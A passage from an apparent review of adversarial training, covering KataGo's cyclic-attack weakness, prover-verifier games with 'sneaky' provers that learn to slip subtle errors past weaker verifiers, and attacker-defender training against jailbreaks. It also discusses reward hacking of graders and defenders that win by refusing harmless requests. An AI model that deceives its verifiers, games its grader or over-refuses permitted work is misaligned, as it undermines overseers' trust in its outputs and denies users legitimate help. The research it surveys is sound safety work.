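In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different variant of the cyclic attack.

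*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was this practice on attack positions, which KataGo's developers had continued and expanded. The second was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

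The table gives the results against newly trained attackers. The networks date from 2024 or earlier.

| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move by the defended program | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
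| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones so it can recapture, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. The network had trained with this rule and even received an input marking the moves it prohibits.

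Repeated adversarial training worked well against attackers that KataGo had already faced. After each round, it quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. But the next attacker usually found another version of the cyclic attack, perhaps with a smaller group inside the ring. These differences look minor to people, who can defend against one version about as easily as another.

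The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final program. The nine rounds still made attacks harder, since the same attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, even with more training. Neither team rules out that enough adversarial training would make attacks on KataGo require too much computing power to be practical. But finding the attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

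The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the root cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions.

Later work has reduced the weakness without showing that it is gone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju and colleagues, combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut the attack's estimated success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. That estimate came from 24 of Wang and colleagues' existing games, so it doesn't show how the network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it. The paper's full-board networks also learned from human games, not self-play. In 2026 KataGo released its own transformer networks, which the analysis service AI Sensei says make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. No one seems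 to have published a test of these networks against new cyclic attackers. KataGo's developer, David Wu, says it now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but he considers the research problem unsolved.

### Strength against known opponents

KataGo's self-play shows that it can beat strong players who play as it does, but doesn't measure its exploitability. A player's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against it than under perfect play by both sides. This is zero at equilibrium. Idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but KataGo's training stopped far short of one.

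Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a game as large as Go. An attacker that wins proves that a weakness exists, but one that loses may have missed a weakness because it searched badly. In three of the nine rounds, the attackers did relatively poorly, which made KataGo look more robust. The final attacker also beat the KataGo versions from those rounds, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

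This matters for McAleer's plan to harden a grader by training it against a generator. A grader that catches 95% of its training partner's hacks may still fail against a new generator. A better test would freeze the grader and train several new attackers against it from different starting points, with enough computing power that their failure to fool it would be evidence that the grader is robust. Such a test is easy to score in Go, but not on tasks without ground truth.

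### Forgetting and disengagement

Researchers knew long before KataGo that training opponents together could produce either rapid progress or none. W. Daniel Hillis's *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990) reported an early success. Hillis used simulated evolution to design sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put 16 numbers in order. Alongside them he evolved a population of test cases, which scored higher when the networks failed to sort them. The best network evolved against these tests needed 61 comparisons, compared with 65 without them and 60 for the best known design.

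One common failure is forgetting, which Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack addressed in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* (2003). Suppose an overseer learns to catch wrong doses in medical advice, and the generator stops making that mistake. The overseer sees no more wrong doses, so its reward no longer maintains the skill. If the overseer forgets it, the generator can later return to wrong doses and succeed. Forgetting can contribute to the cycling that simple learning rules produce, but it can also happen once, without a cycle.

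Disengagement is a failure in which one side wins every time, so the results don't show which changes help either side. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) gives a simple example in which each player was a number and the higher number won. When one population got far enough ahead, its members won every contest. Selection could no longer favour the higher numbers within either population, and random mutations could then undo earlier progress.

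The same thing happens in GRPO when an overseer rejects every answer in a group. A critic that wins nearly every debate creates a similar problem for its opponent.

### Opponent pools, leagues and handicaps

The usual remedy for forgetting is to store old opponents and keep playing them. Ficici and Pollack's memory stored a mixture of past strategies chosen to hold up against the others in the memory. Similarly, the training data for Tseng and colleagues' defended networks still contained games from every earlier round, which probably explains why the networks continued to beat old attackers.

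Training against past versions of itself prepares an agent only for tactics that those versions used. League training adds opponents trained to find new weaknesses. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaStar this way in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The main agents played themselves and past members of the league, with more games against opponents that often beat them. "Main exploiters" trained to beat the current main agents, while "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses across the whole league. The researchers added frozen copies of the exploiters to the league, so the main agents had to keep defending against them. They also reset main exploiters to their starting point, which encouraged the exploiters to find different attacks.

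AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players, but that doesn't show it was unexploitable. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested league training in the fighting game Street Fighter, along with policy-space response oracles, a method that repeatedly adds a new player trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. Both made the agents harder to exploit, but a newly trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against the agents from every method tested. People also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

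The choice of opponents can matter a great deal. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several training recipes for a card game with chance and hidden information. In one recipe, agents played nearly 60% of their late-training games against fixed opponents instead of snapshots of themselves. These agents did best against all four outside opponents (a random player, a hand-written program and two language models), but finished near the bottom of a playoff among the trained agents. A developer who chose an agent using only the playoff would have rejected the recipe that worked best against the outside opponents.

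*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league of its strong past versions, a broader collection of older versions, and hand-made players with faults such as excessive aggression. The equivalent for an overseer would be training on old hacks and deliberately flawed answers alongside the generator's latest work.

Handicapping the stronger side is one way to deal with disengagement. In *Combating Coevolutionary Disengagement by Reducing Parasite Virulence* (2004), John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock changed that side's reward so that it earned less for winning every contest than for winning somewhat fewer. This favoured opponents that the weaker side could sometimes beat.

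Wang and colleagues' Go attacker started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full KataGo, so they first trained it against an early, weaker version. They moved to a stronger version whenever the attacker won often enough. Once it could beat the latest network, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

### Where the guarantee ends

Noam Brown, who built poker programs before joining OpenAI, explains the appeal of self-play on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees a player won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose at random. Drabent notes in *Beyond Zero-Sum* that all equilibrium strategies are equally safe, so it doesn't matter which one training finds.

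Brown argues that people's intuitions about self-play are overfitted to games like Go and chess. According to *Lecture 06* (2025), notes on a lecture he gave in October 2025, many of self-play's useful properties disappear outside that class of games. In driving, for example, everyone keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping right. A driver who has practised only with copies of themselves that keep left will crash in a country where people keep right.

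Adversarial training also needs changes when players are supposed to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) uses Overcooked, a game where two players prepare meals together. An attacker rewarded for lowering the team's score can sabotage the cooking, which reveals nothing about its partner's mistakes. The paper instead limits the attacker to behaviour that would make sense with some possible partner. One such attacker revealed that its partner relied on the two players passing each other clockwise, and that the partner got stuck when they didn't.

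Many language tasks fall outside Brown's favourable class because the roles share goals or have rewards that don't sum to zero. A developer can make a contest zero-sum by giving one model a point whenever a judge rules against the other. But the guarantee then applies only to winning the judge's verdict, so if the judge prefers a persuasive falsehood, the equilibrium strategy may be to supply one. Go avoids this problem because its scoring rules determine who wins.

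Tests can check code, but self-play can still go wrong if a model writes them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) considers a challenger that sets problems for a solver and earns reward when they are hard. The challenger could write a test that passes only if the code exactly matches the original file, so a solver that fixed the bug in any other way would fail. The paper notes that a challenger can still be useful if it produces varied problems without learning its own best strategy.

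## Provers trained against verifiers

A school mathematics problem has a known final answer, so a program can reliably check the result. The written solution is harder to check because it can be too long or confused for a reader to tell whether it is right, and on a new problem the reader has no answer key. Prover-verifier games try to train models to write solutions that a weaker overseer can check.

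In this game the generator, called the prover, writes a solution, and a less capable verifier scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The verifier learns to score solutions from problems with known answers, and the prover gets more reward when the verifier's score is high.

The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power tests the claims of a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. A good proof system is complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning no prover can convince the verifier of a false one.

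### Why the verifier should commit first

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues asked whether two neural networks could find such a system by training against each other. In their game, the verifier earns reward for answering yes-or-no questions correctly, while the prover always argues for "yes". The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

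The outcome depends on the order of three events: the verifier fixes its strategy, the prover fixes its strategy, and both see the particular problem. Anil and colleagues analyzed all eight possible orders, assuming that at least one verifier strategy is complete and sound.

| Order | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, then the prover and the problem in either order (2 orders) | Yes | Nothing |
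| Both players at once, then the problem (1 order) | No, but every complete and sound system is an equilibrium | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, then verifier, then the problem (1 order) | No | The prover sends useless messages |
| The problem before the verifier's move (4 orders) | No | The verifier just fixes on the right answer to that problem |

Suppose the prover goes first and half the true answers are yes. If it commits to sending informative evidence, the verifier learns to read the evidence and confidently answers "no" whenever that is correct, which heavily penalizes the prover. If the prover instead sends the same message every time, the verifier's best strategy is to give "yes" a 50% probability. This penalizes the prover less on average, so it sends the constant message and the verifier learns nothing from it.

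Now suppose the verifier goes first and commits to accepting only evidence it can check. The prover's best response is to supply that evidence whenever it exists. When the true answer is no, the verifier will reject anything the prover sends. If the verifier's checks had a gap, the prover would exploit it and the verifier would lose reward, so the verifier does better with a strategy that has no gap. Commitment helps the verifier much as it helps the overseer in the inspection game.

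If the prover and verifier move at the same time, they can get stuck. The prover has no reason to send useful messages if the verifier ignores them all, and the verifier has no reason to stop ignoring them if they are useless.

Anil and colleagues tried the game on small images that each contained a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover always argued that the plus was blue. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus. When there wasn't one, it sent the location of the most similar patch, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim.

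The verifier's accuracy during training might have been high only because it had learned to recognise a "tell", an incidental feature of the prover's messages that gives away a false claim. To check this, the researchers froze the verifier and trained the prover further, then searched directly for messages that would fool the verifier. In the best of four runs, it still rejected about 99% or more of false claims, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none.

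The theory gives less assurance than the table suggests. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, proved that the link between equilibria and reliable proof systems can break when the players have a wider choice of strategies than Anil and colleagues allowed. They restored the link by judging the verifier on its worst-case performance instead of its average, but neural network training normally optimizes the average. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly distinguishes soundness, which must hold against every prover, from performance averaged over a set of tasks. Experiments can measure average performance, but they can test soundness only against provers that somebody has trained.

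### Helpful and sneaky provers at OpenAI

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time to check solutions made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

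Kirchner and colleagues then trained a prover against a verifier, using models from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to the dataset and gave half the problems to each player, so the two never trained on the same one. Each round went as follows:

1. The verifier started from its original weights and learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training data came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
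2. The researchers froze the verifier and trained the prover, also from its original weights. An instruction gave the prover one of two roles at random. The "helpful" role earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones.
3. The new solutions went into the verifier's training data for the next round.

The reward depended on how a solution's score compared with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scored 0.8 above average earned 0.8 if it fitted the role and −0.8 if it didn't. A solution at or below the average earned −1, whether it was right or wrong, so the prover had a strong incentive to be convincing in either role.

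A reward that put the role first worked less well. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed distinct styles that let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could indeed separate the roles throughout that training. Anil and colleagues had worried about the same kind of "tell".

The verifier moves first in each round, as it should according to the theory. However, it trains only on earlier attacks, not on the prover's best response to its new strategy. Each verifier can therefore still have gaps, and the attacks that exploit them become part of the next verifier's training data.

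#### Did the verifier become harder to fool?

The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find convincing mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues also froze verifiers from different rounds and trained separate attackers against them with three different rewards. This is close to the test needed in light of the Go results. From the second round on, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack for 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until a later round. The defence clearly improved, although attackers with more steps might have succeeded.

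Training was unstable and produced poor solutions when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict its mistakes. The researchers couldn't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused either result.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution is sensible except that it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

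#### Did people find the solutions easier to check?

The researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions from the helpful prover and the comparison models, allowing 45 seconds per solution and no calculator. They excluded four people whose answers were no better than chance and collected almost 16,000 judgments. People became faster and more accurate as the rounds progressed. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct.

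This is good evidence of a real improvement, since these people's judgments played no part in the training. There is weaker evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch. It comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the model might then be able to mislead people too. In OpenAI's version, the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions. A developer who released the helpful prover would therefore also release the sneaky one, unless further training removed the sneaky behavior.

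#### The legibility tax

The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

They thought their estimate might be too pessimistic, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn its reasoning into a clear solution. This would also avoid putting training pressure on the first model's reasoning, since such pressure could lead the model to hide its intentions.

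More recent models show a similar but looser pattern. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they reached the right answer. Across 12 open models, reasoning from the more accurate ones tended to help less (correlation −0.39). One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had the third-highest accuracy and the most helpful reasoning, so a model can be both accurate and easy to follow.

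### A separate solver and translator

Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, built the two-model system. They trained a solver only for correctness, then froze it. A translator rewrites each solution for a small verifier to check. A "faithful" translator has to keep the solver's final answer, while a "sneaky" one has to argue for a wrong answer. The sneaky translator is given the correct answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

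The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B, both old models by 2026. The verifier got half of the 16,000 school problems, and the solver and translators got the other half. The solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem.

Training ran for eight rounds. In each round, the translators trained against the latest verifier, and then a new verifier trained on translations from every round so far, with each round counting twice as much as the one before. After round 2, for example, four sevenths of the verifier's data came from the newest translators. Both models restarted from their original weights each round.

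The translator writes four versions of a solution, and the training program rescales the verifier's scores so that they average zero and have a standard deviation of one. It then assigns the reward:

| Translation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Its final answer doesn't fit the role | −2 (role penalty) |
| The answer fits, but the score is average or lower | −2 (score penalty) |
| The answer fits and the score is above average | The rescaled score |
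| As in the row above, but a faithful translation of a wrong solution | Minus the rescaled score |

The last row is meant to discourage persuasive versions of the solver's mistakes, but the score penalty favors them. Suppose the solver is wrong, all four translations keep its answer, and their rescaled scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their rewards are then −1, −1, −2 and −2. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the other three, so the two convincing versions get an advantage of +0.67 and the two unconvincing ones get −0.67.

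Training therefore still favours the more convincing versions of a wrong solution, a third as strongly as it would if the solution were right. In any group of four, a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.73, so an above-average translation of a wrong answer always gets more than −2. A perfect verifier would still reject the wrong answer, but a real one might accept it.

#### What happened to accuracy

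Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 new problems from the same dataset:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by the faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The combined system loses almost no accuracy, but its design makes this result very likely because the faithful translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator ended with that answer 99.8% of the time, which shows that it can copy an answer reliably.

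The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit of the new design. The prover in the ordinary game started at 9.6% accuracy and had to learn mathematics and clear writing at the same time, with no space to work out the answer first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of working space could be another main cause of the gap. They also changed several details of OpenAI's method and stopped the ordinary game in its fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one.

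The evidence that the translations are easier to check is limited. The sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had become harder to fool. The translations generally became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people.

### A faithful translation can still be unsound

One of Kim and Lee's examples shows the difference. A problem asks for the total number of books a library lent over two days, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver correctly adds 42 and 126 to get 168. By round 8, the faithful translator writes that yesterday's figure was 42 and today's was 126, but leaves out the addition and just gives the answer as 168.

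The sneaky translator from the same round writes the same two steps and answers 126. The steps support this answer at least as well as they support the faithful translator's. To tell which answer is right, a verifier has to identify what the question asks for and do the missing step itself. That is easy here, but on a hard problem the missing step could be the one the verifier most needs to see.

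The training doesn't directly penalise such gaps, because "faithful" means only that the final answers match. The labels also depend only on the final answer, so a solution with bad reasoning and a lucky answer counts as correct, and the verifier learns to accept it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning. The paper found that this difference is smaller for the best and largest models, so the problem may be less serious with a stronger solver.

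A faithful translator also preserves the solver's mistakes. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and Kim and Lee do not report how often their verifier accepted these wrong answers after translation. A developer who wanted to rely on the system would need that number more than the 99.8%.

### What the labels do

The verifier improves because the labels show when a prover has fooled it. If it gives the flawed paint solution a high score, the training program still marks the solution as wrong because the answer key gives $75, and the next verifier learns to score it lower. If the program used the verifier's score instead of the key, it would mark the solution as correct and train the next verifier to score similar solutions highly.

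The sneaky role also depends on labels. Without them, the program can't distinguish a convincing mistake from a correct solution, so it can't determine which to reward.

Correct labels seem to matter more than the sneaky role. In another version of OpenAI's experiment, the prover had no role and only tried to get a high score. Its solutions eventually became convincing but wrong. Verifiers trained on these solutions with correct labels generally became harder to exploit in the same way, but they didn't always resist other attacks. A pilot study found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions.

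Hammond and Adam-Day's experiment with computer programs suggests the same thing. GPT-4o argued about whether a program was correct, and GPT-4o-mini gave the verdict. The best forms of the game improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier that had trained alone. The researchers then replaced some of the verifier's verdicts in the training data with the true labels. The verifier that trained alone became much more accurate, and every method did better on its worst cases. Better use of the labels may therefore provide some of the game's apparent benefit.

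The choice of examples to label also matters. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, a verifier learns more from correct labels on situations that its own decisions lead to than from copying an expert. The expert never makes the verifier's mistakes, so the expert's record contains no examples of how to recover from them. A prover that searches for mistakes helps similarly by finding the examples most worth labelling.

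None of these experiments trained a prover and verifier on tasks without labels. The test problems were new to the models but of the same kind as the training problems. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that training on many labelled subjects would carry over to unlabelled ones, but they left testing this for future work. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor transferred unevenly, which is a reason for caution about that hope.

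Verifiers may also lack the knowledge they need to check an answer. Roytburg and colleagues found that in mathematics, weak models were better at judging reasoning from the models whose reasoning had helped them most. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They attribute the difference to missing knowledge. A verifier can redo a written-out calculation, but it can't confirm a fact it doesn't know, however clearly the prover states it.

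The same applies to the medicine adviser. A small verifier can check the arithmetic of a dose, but judging advice about a fever takes medical knowledge, and clear writing could make a false claim easier to believe. Before using a verifier on such questions, a developer could leave one labelled subject out of its training and measure how often new provers fool it on that subject.

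## Attackers and defenders trained together for safety

The prover experiments relied on an answer key to show when a prover had fooled the verifier. There is no answer key for whether a chatbot's reply would help someone commit fraud, but several teams have used a similar game to train models to refuse harmful requests, even disguised ones.

Training starts with plain requests, each labeled harmful or harmless. An attacker model rewrites them, trying to disguise harmful requests so that they draw harmful answers and to make harmless ones look suspicious enough to refuse. The defender model sees only the rewritten requests, and should refuse the harmful ones and help with the rest. A judge model scores each exchange, and both the attacker and the defender are trained on the score. The defender is the generator, and the attacker acts as a critic by finding requests that the defender handles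 badly.

The labels are a kind of ground truth about the original requests. But the judge has to decide whether a rewritten request keeps its original meaning and whether the reply is harmful, and it can be wrong about both.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method first released in June 2025. A single model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. Before each move, it writes reasoning that the other role can't see.

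The judge, a small model called WildGuard, decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains reward for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the reverse of these rewards, plus a bonus if rewriting the request didn't change whether it was harmful.

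Training includes harmless requests because a defender could otherwise win by refusing everything. Even with them, refusing can be the better choice. If the label for harm is worth 1 point and the label for refusal 0.5, refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one earns 1.5. Refusing a harmless request still earns 0.5, while giving a harmful answer earns −1.5. If the defender can't tell which kind of request it has, refusing earns more on average whenever the chance of harm is above 25%. GRPO's rescaling within each group would largely cancel this bias, but Self-RedTeam rescales rewards over a whole batch, which preserves it.

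### What the safety guarantee covers

The theory behind Self-RedTeam uses a simplified version of the game with a minimax objective:

minimise over attackers, and maximise over defenders, the average of *r*(request, reply)

Here *r* is the judge's score. It is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and a plain refusal scores 0. Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible request. The proof is short:

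1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe reply to some request.
2. An attacker could send that request every time, so the defender's average score would be −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well.
3. The defender could instead refuse everything and score 0. It can therefore gain by changing its strategy, so this was not an equilibrium.

The result does not establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, as the paper acknowledges. "Safe" also means only that the judge rates a reply as safe, so the guarantee can hold even if the model gives harmful replies that the judge always misses. A model that refuses every request would also satisfy the guarantee.

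In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out another gap. When the defender's replies vary at random, the argument shows only that their average score on each request is at least zero. A defender that scores 0.5 nine times and −1 once averages 0.35, although one reply in ten is unsafe. They use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every request, including those the attacker never sends. At that equilibrium, every reply the defender might give is safe. But they say that computing it exactly is generally intractable for large language models, so their training only approximates it.

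### Did playing both roles help?

Liu and colleagues report safety improvements of up to 95% across 14 benchmarks, 11 with fixed requests and three with attacks that adapt to the model. The 95% is a relative reduction on plain harmful requests, where the share that drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. That share stayed much higher when the requests were disguised.

The next table compares self-play with training the defender alone. Both versions also trained on ordinary helpful answers to preserve conversational quality. The WildJailbreak dataset supplied the plain requests for training, and the WildJailbreak test uses disguised requests from the same dataset. HarmBench combines attacks from many methods, and DAN collects attacks that people have used on chatbots.

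| Model | Test | Attack success before training | Defender trained alone | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAN | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
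| Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DAN | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training the defender, with or without self-play. Self-play helped consistently on WildJailbreak, the test closest to the training data, but made little difference on DAN and helped on HarmBench only for the 14B model. The comparison doesn't show whether the attacker needs to learn. The defender-only version seems to have trained on plain requests, so self-play may have helped just by adding disguised ones.

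The adaptive attacks gave similar results for the Qwen models, with an average relative reduction of 31.3%. Attacks spread over several messages still succeeded 80% of the time against the 7B model, down from 88%.

Self-play had a clearer effect on the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, it came to rely on one tactic. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each method into 35 tactics and assigned 86% of the frozen-defender attacks to the same one. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The self-play attacks also scored 17.8% higher than the frozen-defender attacks on a measure of how much attacks differ in meaning. They scored only about 4% higher than attacks from the original model before any attack training, so self-play seems mostly to have prevented a loss of variety.

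The effect on general ability was mixed. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. But on IFEval, where a program checks whether a model has followed instructions such as a length limit, accuracy fell by about 6 to 9 percentage points for the four standard models. The 14B model's win rate in a comparison of chat quality dropped from 36.9% to 21.0% without the extra training on helpful answers, but was 38.1% with it.

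### Shared or separate weights

Using one model for both roles saves memory and avoids training a second model. Self-play took 44–48% longer than training the defender alone, which roughly matches the increase in training examples. Liu and colleagues also argue that a model attacking itself can find and correct its own blind spots. The Go results give some reason to doubt this, since a copy of KataGo shared the original's misjudgments and didn't exploit them.

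Sharing weights can also cause one role's behaviour to appear in the other. In a sample of attacks, Llama-3.1-8B refused to write the attack 25% of the time when playing the attacker, apparently because its safety training carried over. The Qwen models refused about 0.1% of the time or less.

Leakage from the attacker role into the defender role could matter more. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. The same concern arose with OpenAI's helpful and sneaky provers. The Self-RedTeam paper recommends extra safeguards against misuse of the attacker role, such as a classifier that monitors the model's inputs and outputs.

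AdvGame, the method from Paulus and colleagues, uses separate models for the attacker and defender, so a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker for testing. No experiment in these papers changes only whether the attacker and defender share weights, so it is unknown how much sharing affects safety.

### When useless replies count as a win

AdvGame also changes the attacker's reward. Its judge rates the defender higher for answering harmless requests helpfully and for "deflecting" harmful ones, which means giving safe information on a related subject. In a strictly zero-sum game, the attacker would be rewarded whenever the defender did badly by these standards. It could then earn reward by sending a confusing request that made the defender produce gibberish, which would reveal nothing about the defender's safety.

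Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish produces neither result, so the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless ones look harmful. The game is no longer zero-sum, because both players can do badly at once.

This problem depends on how the judge scores replies. Under Self-RedTeam's three labels, a gibberish reply to a harmless request would probably count as harmless and not a refusal, so the defender would get full reward. That scoring risks giving the defender little incentive to be useful, which fits the drop in chat quality without the extra training. AdvGame's experiments don't include a zero-sum version, so they don't show how much the swap helped.

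### Comparisons instead of scores

The judge in AdvGame picks the better of two replies, while Self-RedTeam's judge labels each reply separately. Paulus and colleagues expected comparisons to be more reliable because language models score inconsistently. For the attacker, the judge compares two rewritten requests along with the replies to them.

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B, using GPT-4o to decide whether an attack had succeeded. They also changed one part of the method at a time:

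| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame without training the attacker to win | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame with scores instead of comparisons | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The last row concerns which version of each model writes the training text. AdvGame uses a version whose weights are a running average of recent ones, so each model's opponent changes more gradually. Removing this average worsened the results most, perhaps because each side then overreacts to the other's latest changes, as in the inspection game.

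Training the attacker helped, especially on WildJailbreak, but less than the averaging or the comparisons did. The version that used scores had higher rewards on validation data but was less safe on these tests, and the same happened with a smaller judge. Paulus and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking, which is consistent with the experiments with fixed graders.

The difference between AdvGame and Self-RedTeam is large, but it doesn't all come from the design of the game. AdvGame used a judge with 32 billion parameters for Qwen, while WildGuard has 7 billion. AdvGame's runs could also use up to 768 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 8 to 16 for Self-RedTeam on the same type of chip.

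### Winning by refusing

A model can easily keep attack success low by refusing too many requests. The next table gives five examples of how often models complied with harmless requests. XSTest contains harmless questions that use alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" a computer process. The harmless part of WildJailbreak is harder because the whole request is written to resemble an attack. The judges differ between papers, so small differences between rows from different methods mean little.

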